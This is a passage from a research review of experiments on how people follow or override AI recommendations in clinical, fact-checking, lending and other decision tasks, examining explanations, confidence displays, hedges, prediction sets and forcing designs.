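An explanation can change both the share of right recommendations that people follow and the share of wrong ones that they override. If it helps people recognise mistakes, they override more of the wrong recommendations without a matching rise in overrides of right ones. If it is merely persuasive, they agree more often with both right and wrong recommendations.

Persuasion can look like better judgement when researchers report only accuracy. Write q for the share of recommendations that are right, f for the share of right ones that people follow, and c for the share of wrong ones that they override. In a decision with two options, accuracy is

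q × f + (1 − q) × c.

Suppose an explanation makes people accept both right and wrong recommendations ten percentage points more often. Then f, the share of right recommendations they accept, rises by ten points, and c, the share of wrong ones they reject, falls by ten. If q is the share of recommendations that are right, accuracy rises by 10 × (2q − 1) points. With an AI that is right three times in four, that is five points, although nobody has become better at spotting mistakes. The sum f + c, which does not change here, is a simple measure of how well people tell right recommendations from wrong ones. It is 100% for someone who accepts recommendations at random and 200% for someone who never errs.

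Some experiments cannot measure correct overrides. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, for example, included only cases where the advice was correct, so every override was a mistake.

Gagan Bansal and colleagues pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021) that in many earlier experiments the AI was more accurate than the participants, so anything that made participants agree with it more often also made them more accurate. Bansal's team used AI systems that were about as accurate as the participants, in tasks such as judging whether a review was favourable. The AI's advice improved people's decisions, but adding explanations did not improve them further. The explanations made participants more likely to accept a recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

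In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues found conditions under which explanations do help. Their participants solved mazes with a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. When the maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's answer much easier to check, people followed fewer wrong answers. In easy mazes, the explanation made little difference. This supports the verifiability argument, but few medical or military decisions are as easy to check as whether a path crosses a wall.

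### Explanations for clinicians

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested whether explanations help clinicians catch a faulty model. They gave 457 clinicians written cases of patients hospitalized with acute respiratory failure and asked how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. The clinicians judged two cases without AI and six with an AI model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a model with a systematic bias. 231 clinicians saw only the predictions, and 226 also saw image-based explanations.

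Without AI, the clinicians were 73.0% accurate. The biased model reduced their accuracy to 61.7%, and adding its explanation raised it to only 63.9%. The researchers concluded that explanations did not mitigate the harm from the biased predictions. With the standard model and its explanations, accuracy was 4.4 percentage points higher than without AI.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations in this study highlighted the biased models' use of irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A clinician who noticed this had a good reason to distrust the prediction. But she still had to work out why the model had picked that part of the image, decide that it was irrelevant, and make the diagnosis herself. Fok and Weld's example of a highlighted spot outside the lung raises the same difficulty.

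Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran a larger comparison of explanation types in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, which *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026. One group saw only an AI's diagnosis of a skin condition and the AI's confidence. Other groups also saw a heat map of the areas that had influenced the AI, a set of similar images with the same diagnosis, or a paragraph of reasons from a large language model, a type of AI that generates text.

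The study's 623 lay participants decided whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole. For every participant, the AI was right about ten photographs and wrong about two. Overall, the AI raised their accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%. The table shows how much accuracy changed, in percentage points, when the AI was right and when it was wrong.

| What lay participants saw | AI right | AI wrong |
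|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map added | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images added | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written reasons added | +13.4 | −21.1 |

There were only two possible answers, so when the AI was wrong about a photograph, participants could be right only by overriding it. Every display made these correct overrides less common, and written reasons had the largest effect. In one case, the AI mistook an unusual mole for a melanoma, and the written reasons included the mismatch between the mole's two halves. A mismatch can be a sign of cancer, but a lay person has no way of knowing how much weight to give it.

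Whether written reasons are worthwhile depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. With written reasons, participants correctly judged an average of about 0.48 more of the ten photographs that the AI had judged correctly, and about 0.13 fewer of the two it had misjudged, than when they saw only the diagnosis and confidence. Written reasons therefore reduce total harm unless following a wrong recommendation is more than about 3.7 times as bad as overriding a right one. If only one recommendation in fifty were wrong, as in the claims reviewer's files, and people reacted in the same way, that threshold would rise to about 36 times. Persuasive reasons can be useful when a system is very accurate, but they make people less likely to stop its remaining errors.

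The 153 primary care physicians in the study had a harder task. They typed in up to three diagnoses for each image and, without AI, put the right one first only 11.5% of the time. AI advice raised this by 21.5 percentage points on average. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports a gain of 25.8 points with the AI's diagnosis and confidence alone and 17.7 points with written reasons, but the difference was not statistically significant. Wrong advice had almost no effect on the physicians' accuracy, whichever explanation they saw.

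Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that physicians can resist bad advice, but the low starting accuracy makes the result less reassuring. A physician who is right about one image in nine has little accuracy to lose, and her score stays the same if she replaces her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's. The researchers partly addressed this by giving the same task to 320 medical students. The students deferred to the AI more than the physicians did, so the difficulty of the task cannot be the whole explanation.

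In Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, the study's lead author, Orson Xu, suggests that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI's reasons against their training, while lay people may form their opinion from those reasons. The written reasons also brought physicians' confidence closer to their accuracy. This could help a physician decide when to ask a colleague, even if it does not help her find the right diagnosis.

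Final accuracy was about the same for participants who saw the AI's answer before giving their own and those who saw it afterwards. But seeing it first increased the share of participants who were never right when the AI was wrong. That share rose by an average of 8.4 percentage points among lay participants, which was not statistically significant, and by 19.0 points among physicians who saw written reasons. These figures are rough because each participant saw only two or three wrong AI diagnoses, so one lucky guess was enough to keep someone from being counted.

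A radiology experiment found a clearer benefit. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group worked alone. The others received advice from the language model GPT-4 in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

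The researchers conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists find and correct the AI's errors, but their figures do not show this benefit over the plain diagnosis. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the AI 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% with the plain diagnosis. Radiologists in both groups correctly overrode the AI about 70% of the time.

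Part of the gain came from better advice. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step made it right in 80% of the cases instead of 75%. When its diagnosis was right but its explanation contained an error, radiologists followed the diagnosis 94.0% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 81.2% with the plain version. The advantage of step-by-step reasoning remained after the researchers adjusted for the accuracy of the advice, but it was no longer significant when they kept only the cases on which all versions of the advice had been right or all had been wrong. There were 20 cases in total, so the figures for wrong advice rest on about five cases in one group and four in the other.

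### Why the clinical results differ

The headline figures use different comparisons. The 12.2-point gain in the radiology experiment is the difference between having an AI with explanations and having no AI. The plain diagnosis accounted for 5.0 of those points, although that smaller gain could have been due to chance. The lay participants' losses in the skin study come only from cases in which the AI was wrong. Reporting only an average for the radiologists and only the loss on wrong advice for the lay participants would make explanations look good in one study and dangerous in the other, even if people had reacted to them in the same way.

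The explanations also gave people different things to check. In the radiology cases, the step-by-step reasoning cited symptoms and scan findings that a specialist could look up in the file. In the study of respiratory failure, the explanation showed which part of an image had influenced the model, and clinicians had to supply the medical argument themselves. A lay person reading about a mole's uneven border could see the border but not judge what it meant.

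Experience probably matters too. The radiologists had an average of 13.6 years of medical experience and were working in their own field, while the physicians in the skin study were not dermatologists. But explanations are not always useful to experts. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* reports an experiment in which 86 intensive-care doctors chose drug doses. An AI's suggestions strongly influenced their prescriptions, and a simple explanation of which features had mattered most did not add to that influence. The doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were did not correlate with whether the explanations had changed their prescriptions, so a hospital cannot find out whether an explanation affects decisions by asking staff whether they like it.

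### Explanations as persuasion

*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which an AI's written explanations led evaluators to reject promising ideas. The press reported on the experiment in 2026. The researchers worked with MIT Solve, which runs competitions for projects with a social purpose. They asked 228 evaluators to screen 48 proposals for improving access to health care, and collected 3,002 decisions. Some evaluators worked alone, some saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or reject each proposal, and some also saw its written reasons.

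Evaluators with AI were 19% more likely to make the decision that the AI recommended, especially when it recommended rejection. Adding written reasons to the recommendation increased compliance but did not improve the quality of decisions. In this version of the paper, both groups with AI made better decisions than evaluators who worked alone.

The later version is less favourable to explanations. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes it as finding that recommendations improved decisions only when they came without written reasons. With reasons, evaluators followed more of the AI's wrong rejections, and so turned down more proposals that a panel of human experts would have advanced. The paper attributes this to evaluators "substituting persuasive text for independent verification".

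*AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a summary of the paper by the technology firm Okoone, reports that evaluators agreed with the AI about 75% of the time in both groups that saw its recommendations, compared with 54% among those who worked alone. The written reasons appear to have changed which recommendations people accepted more than how many, which the overall agreement rate would not have shown.

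*The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, 2025), an earlier report on the experiment, found that written reasons increased compliance by 12 percentage points on subjective criteria but made no significant difference on objective ones. Mouse movements also showed that evaluators who looked more closely at the AI's objective grounds for rejection overrode it more often, especially when it gave reasons. People who read reasons critically may therefore benefit from them, even if the average evaluator does not. It is also uncertain which decisions were wrong, because the benchmark was a few experts' judgement of early ideas, and nobody yet knows which of those ideas would have succeeded.

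*Innovating with Generative AI* (De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues, 2026) recommends that firms withhold an AI's reasons when people screen new ideas. It suggests asking the AI for the strongest case for an idea before anyone scores it. The claims reviewer could similarly read the best argument for keeping the patient in the clinic before seeing the proposal to end payment.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) counted all four outcomes in an experiment on used cars. Their 240 participants had some experience of buying or evaluating used cars but were not professional dealers. Each participant judged whether the price in each of 16 listings was reasonable or too high, with advice from an AI that was correct on 75% of them. Three car experts had decided the correct answers in advance. Half of the participants also saw written explanations.

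Participants followed 69.9% of the right recommendations without explanations and 74.6% with them. They overrode 40.0% of the wrong recommendations without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Overall, explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16%. But this improvement came from participants following more of the right recommendations, and the researchers found no sign that they had become better at recognising wrong ones.

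The experiment also tested a display that might have helped people find errors. Half of the participants saw one assessment based only on the photographs and another based only on the technical data, alongside the AI's overall advice. Participants followed the advice more often when the two assessments agreed and behaved much as before when they disagreed, although the researchers had expected disagreement to make people more careful. Correct overrides fell from 41.9% to 35.8%.

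The researchers had selected the listings so that the AI was right equally often whether or not the assessments agreed, so agreement was no reason to trust it more. Outside the experiment, two assessments based on different information may well be more reliable when they agree, so the participants' reaction could be a sensible habit that was mistaken here. Their failure to use the disagreement is harder to defend, although disagreement wasn't evidence of an error in this experiment either.

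These participants overrode 30.5% of the recommendations, and about two thirds of those overrides were mistaken. They made the correct decision between 61.8% and 66.9% of the time, depending on the display, but would have been correct 75% of the time if they had accepted every recommendation. An explanation that led them to stop overriding would therefore have improved their accuracy while letting every wrong recommendation through.

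Explanations can also make people override an AI more often without making them more accurate. Gallaga's *When Should Humans Override AI?* reports on a study by Jakob Schoeffer, Maria De-Arteaga and Niklas Kühl in which an AI predicted from short biographies whether someone was a teacher or a professor. The AI's explanations highlighted words that had influenced its prediction. Some explanations highlighted words related to the job, such as "research" or "schools", and others highlighted words related to gender, such as "he" or "she".

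Participants were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the AI when the highlighted words concerned gender, because they suspected bias. These overrides were no more accurate than the others. Fok and Weld point out that a system can be right for bad reasons. The highlighted words gave participants a reason to distrust the system without helping them identify the person's job.

*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an experiment on parole decisions, reports in its title that explanations can help people correct bias. The experiment used simulated AI recommendations and explanations so that the researchers could control the size and direction of the bias. Explanations based on a known bias may be more useful than a few highlighted words, but a system in real use would first have to detect its own bias. Fairer decisions also don't necessarily include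 more correct overrides, because a person can spread errors more evenly between groups without making fewer errors.

### Evidence instead of a verdict

If people tend to agree with recommendations that come with reasons, a designer could leave out the recommendation. Tim Miller proposed this in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). In his approach, called evaluative AI, the system shows evidence for and against each possible answer, and the person decides which answer the evidence supports. The claims reviewer would see the average length of stay on one side and the physiotherapist's note on the other, but no proposal to end payment.

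Showing people evidence instead of a verdict should make it harder for them to accept an answer without thinking, but only if they read the evidence. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) tested this approach in a behavioural experiment and found no significant improvement in decisions. Participants made limited use of the evidence, and removing the verdict does not give people the time or motivation to form their own.

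A list of alternatives is not enough either. In the radiology experiment, radiologists who saw a list of five possible diagnoses followed the first one 80.0% of the time when both it and its explanation were wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five can seem complete, so doctors stop looking for others. The AI's first choice was also wrong more often in the group that saw the list, and on partly different cases, so some of the gap between groups may be due to the cases themselves. Miller's proposal also requires evidence against each answer, whereas the list mostly ranked its answers by likelihood.

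People used evidence much more in a fact-checking experiment, *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, January 2026). Each of 208 participants judged eight claims, and the AI was wrong about half of them. Everyone saw the AI's verdict and how certain it was. With one click, they could also read the two documents behind the verdict on the same screen. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, and another saw an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain.

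The researchers first planned to ask participants whether each claim was true. In early sessions, people read the documents and largely ignored the AI. The researchers then asked participants to choose between using the AI's verdict and asking for more research, and limited them to five minutes per claim.

Participants said they had used the documents in 67.8% of their decisions, more than any other source of information. Nearly two thirds opened both documents for every claim. In earlier studies that offered links to outside sources, only 10% to 28% of people clicked on them. Easy access to the evidence probably contributed to the higher rate, although these participants also had few other demands on their time.

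The explanations had no significant effect on how often people used the AI's verdict, whether it was right or wrong. But they did make people less likely to open all the documents. Without an explanation, 83% of participants did so, compared with 55% and 57% in the groups with explanations. Some people seem to have relied on the explanation instead of the evidence. Others compared the two and noticed when the AI had misread a document.

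The table compares this experiment with the one on used cars. The last column is the sum of the two rates. A sum of 100 would mean that people could not tell right recommendations from wrong ones at all.

| Experiment and display | Right recommendations followed (%) | Wrong recommendations overridden (%) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mishra and colleagues: advice only | 67.8 | 43.8 | 111.6 |
| Mishra and colleagues: explanation added | 71.9 | 40.0 | 111.9 |
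| Mishra and colleagues: separate assessments added | 72.1 | 36.4 | 108.5 |
| Mishra and colleagues: both added | 77.4 | 35.4 | 112.8 |
| Warren and colleagues: verdict and certainty | 72.8 | 64.5 | 137.3 |
| Warren and colleagues: explanation of the verdict added | 76.1 | 60.5 | 136.6 |
| Warren and colleagues: explanation of the certainty added | 71.4 | 67.9 | 139.3 |

Within each experiment, explanations hardly changed how well participants told right advice from wrong. Participants in the fact-checking experiment were much better at this than those pricing used cars, plausibly because they had easy access to evidence. But every group had that access, so the experiment did not test how people would do without it. Checking a claim against two documents may also be easier than pricing a used car. And fact-checkers could ask for more research without finding the right answer themselves, whereas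 rejecting the AI's view of a price meant choosing the only alternative.

Showing people evidence can also mislead them. When the researchers removed the names of the sources, participants looked for other signs of quality, and some trusted a document more because it contained statistics. An AI that selects the evidence can also leave out a decisive fact. The officer with a four-day-old image might study every item on his screen and still not learn that a family has moved into the building.

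### Combining the experiments

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024), is the best-known summary of this research and pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was more accurate. The losses were concentrated in tasks where people chose between options. Combinations did better when the people alone were more accurate than the AI alone. Explanations from the AI made no significant difference.

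The used-car experiment shows how such a loss arises. The AI was right 75% of the time, but people who could barely tell its mistakes from its correct advice overrode nearly a third of its recommendations. People who are better than the AI at a task are more likely to know which recommendations to reject. An earlier meta-analysis, which Mishra and colleagues cite, also found that AI advice improved performance and that adding explanations did not improve it further.

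More recent work has not overturned this. A 2026 review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, rated only eight (15.7%) of its studies as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant. Another of the eight randomly assigned 118 non-experts to three kinds of explanation. Participants understood and trusted explanations that showed what would have changed the AI's answer more than explanations that highlighted parts of the input, but greater trust does not help when the AI is wrong.

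An average over many experiments can hide explanations that work well, such as those in the maze study. It also usually counts every mistake equally. A hospital might accept slightly lower accuracy from its staff if they stopped a few very harmful recommendations, but a pooled accuracy figure can't show whether an explanation has that effect.

### From short tasks to work under orders

In most of these experiments, the explanation appeared automatically. *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026) describes an experiment by Alex Chan of Harvard Business School in which participants could choose whether to see it. They acted as lending officers and reviewed real requests for $10,000 loans. An AI flagged some borrowers as riskier, and its explanation could have revealed whether race or gender had influenced the result. Many participants chose not to look, most often when their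 bonus depended on whether the loans were repaid.

An explanation that works in a laboratory may therefore be of little benefit to an employer who pays staff for speed or profit. The claims reviewer could open the physiotherapist's note with one click, but she would have a reason not to if reading it might oblige her to refuse and refusing counts against her.

The high share of wrong recommendations may also have kept participants alert. The AI was wrong about one in six photographs in the lay part of the skin study, one in four cars, and half the claims in the fact-checking experiment. Someone who has approved several hundred sound recommendations since the last bad one may stop reading the explanations, and an experiment with 12 or 16 cases is too short to show when that happens.

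Refusing was also easy for the used-car participants. They received a fixed payment of £2.50 and lost nothing by disagreeing with the AI. No supervisor reversed their decisions, and nobody asked them to justify an override. A nurse or an officer who could be punished or overruled for refusing might recognise the same error with the help of the same explanation and still carry out the recommendation.

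Explanations might also affect the implementer's supervisor, but none of these experiments examined this. A reviewer could point to a clear mismatch between the software's reasons and the patient's file to help convince her supervisor, but if the explanation is fluent and wrong, he may use it to overrule her.

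## Experiments on showing uncertainty and on when advice appears

In most experiments, explanations did little to help people tell sound recommendations from wrong ones. Developers can also show how likely the software is to be wrong, or change when people see its recommendation.

A system is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose the claims reviewer's software shows 99% confidence in 900 of her 1,000 files and 89% in the other 100. The software is well calibrated if 9 of the 900 recommendations and 11 of the 100 are harmful, the same total of 20 as before. Her threshold for refusing was a 10% chance of harm, so she should follow the 900 and refuse the 100. That lowers the total cost from 180B to 170B. Calling the physician about the 100 instead of refusing them would lower it to 131B.

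A confidence score has to discriminate as well as be calibrated, which means it has to be lower for harmful recommendations than for sound ones. Software that was right about 98% of files and showed 98% confidence in every one would be perfectly calibrated, but the reviewer could not use its scores to decide which files to question.

### Scores, hedges, sets and warnings

A confidence score is a number attached to one recommendation. A verbal hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but", is vaguer, and a language model can produce one without calculating how uncertain the recommendation is.

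A prediction set lists several possible answers and gets longer when the system is less certain. Conformal prediction builds these sets to contain the right answer at a chosen rate, say 90%. The developer takes 99 patients with known diagnoses whose records the model has not trained on. For each patient, she notes the probability the model gave the right diagnosis, and she finds the cut-off that 90 of the 99 probabilities reach. If the cut-off is 20%, the software lists every diagnosis with a probability of at least 20% for a new patient. If the model gives pneumonia 55%, heart failure 30% and chronic lung disease 15%, the list contains pneumonia and heart failure.

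If new patients come from the same population as the 99, then

P(the set contains the right answer) ≥ 1 − α,

where α is the error rate the developer chose, here 10%. This is an average over all patients. Coverage could be 95% for common conditions and 60% for a rare one. When there are only two options, as in the reviewer's files, an uncertain system lists both, which amounts to making no recommendation.

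The fourth kind of display warns that a case is unlike the training data. A model trained on adults may be 97% confident about a child's X-ray, even though its calibration and the coverage guarantee may not hold for children. The warning is based on comparing the new case with the training cases, so it can appear even when the model's confidence is high. But the model may still be right about an unusual case if it is an easy one, and the warning can then lead people to override a correct recommendation.

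In a randomised trial reported in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024), Jesse Cresswell and colleagues found that people were more accurate with conformal prediction sets than with fixed-size sets that had the same coverage guarantee. The length of a conformal set can indicate how hard a case is, whereas the list in the radiology experiment always had five diagnoses. Dongping Zhang and colleagues found less benefit in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (2024). On easy images, their participants did no better with prediction sets than with the model's single best answer. The sets had some advantage for images unlike the training data, especially when they were short.

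### How people respond to scores and hedges

In an early experiment, people used confidence scores sensibly but gained little from them. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 people to predict from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants made their own prediction and then decided whether to use the AI's. Some saw a message that the model was right "N times out of 10" on similar people, and these numbers were well calibrated.

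People who saw the scores switched to the AI more often when its confidence was above 80%. Without scores, people switched about equally often at every level of confidence. But final decisions were no more accurate with scores. Participants were right 65% of the time on their own, and the AI was right 75% of the time. The cases in which the AI had low confidence were also hard for people, so a low score gave them a good reason to doubt the AI but no better answer. Zhang and colleagues expect scores to help more when the person has information that the model lacks, as the nurse does about the inhaler.

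Small differences in wording can have large effects on how often people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) compared different opening phrases. People relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of those that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% of those that began "I am certain it's". They relied on 68% of answers that began with the plain "I would answer it's", so they treated an answer that expressed no doubt as fairly confident.

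*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) describes two ways in which a model's uncertainty fails to reach its users. The calibration gap is the difference in how closely the model's internal confidence and people's confidence in its answers match the accuracy of those answers. The discrimination gap is the difference in how well the model and its users can tell which answers are probably right and which are probably wrong. People overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the model's usual explanations. Both gaps narrowed when the researchers adjusted the explanations to match the model's internal confidence.

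In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested hedges in AI answers on 404 people, who answered eight yes-or-no medical questions using any resources, including the internet. Three groups also saw answers from an AI search engine, half of which were wrong. In two of these groups, half of the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but…") or in general terms ("There is uncertainty, but…").

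| What participants saw | Correct when the AI was right (%) | Correct when the AI was wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AI answers without hedges | 88.5 | 33.0 |
| General hedges on half of the answers | 88.7 | 40.1 |
| First-person hedges on half of the answers | 90.2 | 47.8 |
| No AI | 77.9 | 64.7 |

First-person hedges increased correct overrides by about 15 percentage points without increasing mistaken ones. This is surprising because the researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other. The hedges seem to have worked by making people check the answers. In the first-person group, participants said they searched the internet themselves for 34.1% of the hedged answers and 23.0% of the unhedged ones.

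Within each group, participants were also less accurate when the AI hedged a correct answer. Those who saw general hedges were right 94.8% of the time when the correct answer was unhedged and 83.1% when it was hedged. First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system, so a company that wants people to keep using its product has a reason to leave them out.

### When the system is confidently wrong

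Even a perfectly calibrated confidence score gives people no reason to question a system's most confident mistakes. In the reviewer's files, 9 of the 20 harmful recommendations come with 99% confidence. The score is accurate, because one in a hundred recommendations at that confidence is harmful, but a reviewer who goes by the score alone will follow all nine.

To catch them, she needs information that the score does not already reflect. The conflict with a therapist's note appeared on 80% of harmful recommendations and 5% of sound ones. If those rates also hold among the 900 confident files, a conflict raises the chance of harm from 1% to about 14%, and she should refuse. But if the software overstated its accuracy by half a percentage point, showing 99.5% in those files while being right only 99% of the time, and she believed it, the same conflict would raise her estimate only to about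 7%, and she would comply.

People in the hedging experiment usually missed wrong answers that came without a hedge. The group that saw general hedges was correct on 32.8% of these, about the same as people who never saw a hedge. The first-person group was correct on 43.6%, so seeing first-person hedges on some answers may have made people more careful about the rest. Both figures are far below the 64.7% accuracy of people who had no AI. Kim and colleagues describe this breakdown as exploratory.

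A run of correct advice can have a similar effect to a high score. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that in the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, the first ten suggestions were always right, to establish the system's credibility, and wrong ones appeared only after that.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Designers can also make it harder to accept a recommendation without thinking. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) calls such measures cognitive forcing functions. Its 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI gave suggestions with explanations and misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the meals.

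The researchers tested three forcing designs. In the first, people had to make their own choice before seeing the AI's suggestion, and could then revise their choice. In the second, they saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button. In the third, they had to wait 30 seconds for it. Other participants saw the suggestion and explanation immediately, and some of them also saw a confidence figure whenever the AI was uncertain.

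When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion from the start followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% in the forcing designs. They found the right ingredient in 8% of these cases, compared with 27% with forcing and 49% without AI. Forcing therefore recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to wrong advice. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, and showing the confidence figure did not help significantly.

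Accuracy over all the meals was almost the same, at 56% with immediate advice and 57% with forcing. These averages imply that when the advice was correct, people found the right ingredient in roughly 72% of cases if they saw it immediately and 67% with forcing. Forcing therefore prevented some overreliance but caused more mistaken overrides. With one wrong recommendation in four, the two effects roughly balanced. If only one in fifty were wrong and people reacted in the same way, forcing would be worthwhile only if following a wrong recommendation were at least 13 times as bad as overriding a sound one, and for the claims reviewer it is nine times as bad.

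Participants found the forcing designs more complex, and those who liked a system more also tended to do worse when its advice was wrong. With the forcing designs, the share of fully correct answers in cases with wrong advice rose from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy hard thinking. Among the rest, it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance.

Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's advice can make people stick to it. Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, analysed four medical studies with 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions. They measured self-anchoring, in which clinicians keep their own wrong answer even though the AI offered the right one. Among clinicians reading MRI scans, it was strong enough to undermine the AI's potential benefit. In the skin study by Xu and colleagues, final accuracy was about the same whether the AI's advice or the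 person's own answer came first.

*AI‑augmented decision‑making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) compared immediate and later advice from a much more accurate system. Participants judged whether two photographs showed the same man, with help from a real face-recognition model that was right 92.5% of the time. In the first experiment, participants who could choose whether to see the model's answer asked for it in about a quarter of cases, and then followed it more often than people who saw it automatically. They asked when they were unsure, so they were poorly placed to notice the model's mistakes.

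In another experiment, 86 participants first decided alone, and the software showed its answer only if it disagreed with theirs. They ended up right 93.17% of the time, slightly more often than the model alone and not significantly more often than with immediate advice. The breakdown is less favourable:

| When the advice appeared | Right predictions followed (%) | Wrong predictions overridden (%) |
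|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 94.0 | 71.7 |
| After a decision, only in case of disagreement | 95.7 | 62.4 |

(The percentages follow from the shares of each kind of error that Kokje and colleagues report. For the second row, they include cases in which the person and the model agreed from the start.)

The design with the higher accuracy let more of the model's mistakes through. In about a quarter of the cases where the model was wrong, participants had already made the same mistake on their own, so the software showed nothing and they had no reason to look again. In another 12%, they had been right but switched to the model's wrong answer when the software showed it. Each participant saw only three wrong predictions in each condition, but the difference between the designs was statistically significant. In a hospital, software that showed advice only when it differed from the staff's judgment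 would give no protection against mistakes that the staff and the model both make.

### Adjusting the advice to the user's trust

A pause in every case wastes time when the user is already being careful. Srinivasan and Thomason tried intervening only when users trusted the AI very much or very little in *Adjust for Trust* (2026). Participants worked through 30 science questions or, if they were doctors, 30 diagnoses. They answered, saw the AI's answer and confidence, answered again and learned whether they and the AI had been right. Then they rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

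The doctors' trust rating predicted how they would treat the next recommendation. When they initially disagreed with the AI, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses if their trust was high and 8% if it was lower. In such cases, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses if their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

The software added reasons in favour of its answer when trust was below 5, and reasons why the answer might be wrong when trust was above 8. The researchers added the share of wrong answers that people accepted to the share of right answers that they rejected. Supporting reasons reduced this sum by 9% to 38% when trust was low, and opposing reasons reduced it by 19% to 36% when trust was high. These are relative reductions when the software intervened, and the effect over all cases was smaller. Showing the same text every time helped less and sometimes did harm.

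A ten-second pause before the final decision also reduced overreliance when trust was high. A ten-second delay before the AI's answer, with a message that it was "thinking", did not help people with low trust. The combination of supporting reasons and counter-arguments also worked with a real language model. At moments of high trust, people who had first disagreed with the model accepted 42.4% of its wrong answers instead of 56.4%.

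Most workplaces could not copy this arrangement because it depends on people rating their trust after every case and learning immediately whether the AI was right. The claims reviewer may never hear how a patient managed at home. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from earlier answers, but their best estimate correlated only moderately with people's ratings (about 0.5). The medical results also need repeating because each group had only 20 doctors. An employer who wanted compliance could use half of the method, giving sceptical staff more reasons to agree but not giving trusting staff any reasons to doubt. The researchers warn against using the method to manipulate people.

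### Time pressure

All of these designs take time. A 30-second wait on each of the reviewer's forty files would add 20 minutes to her day, and she would probably get no extra time for it. In some reported cases from insurance and the military, people approved recommendations within seconds.

In *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2022), Charvi Rastogi and colleagues varied how much time people had to decide. People given more time stuck less closely to the AI's answer. The researchers then gave people longer when the AI's confidence was low. Together with an explanation, this improved decisions when the AI was wrong and had low confidence. This is a sensible use of limited time, but it gives people the least time to catch mistakes the AI makes with high confidence.

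In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2024), Siddharth Swaroop and colleagues gave people logic puzzles to solve with AI assistance. Time pressure changed which kinds of assistance were most useful, and people who tended to overrely on AI used the assistance differently from those who did not. A display that works well in an unhurried experiment may therefore be the wrong choice for an emergency department. When a system is very accurate and delay is dangerous, following its advice quickly can save more patients than checking it first.

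### What training achieves

Employers often respond to overreliance by training their staff. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* is a randomised trial of how well physicians with such training resist wrong advice. The 44 participants, who took part in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, had all completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

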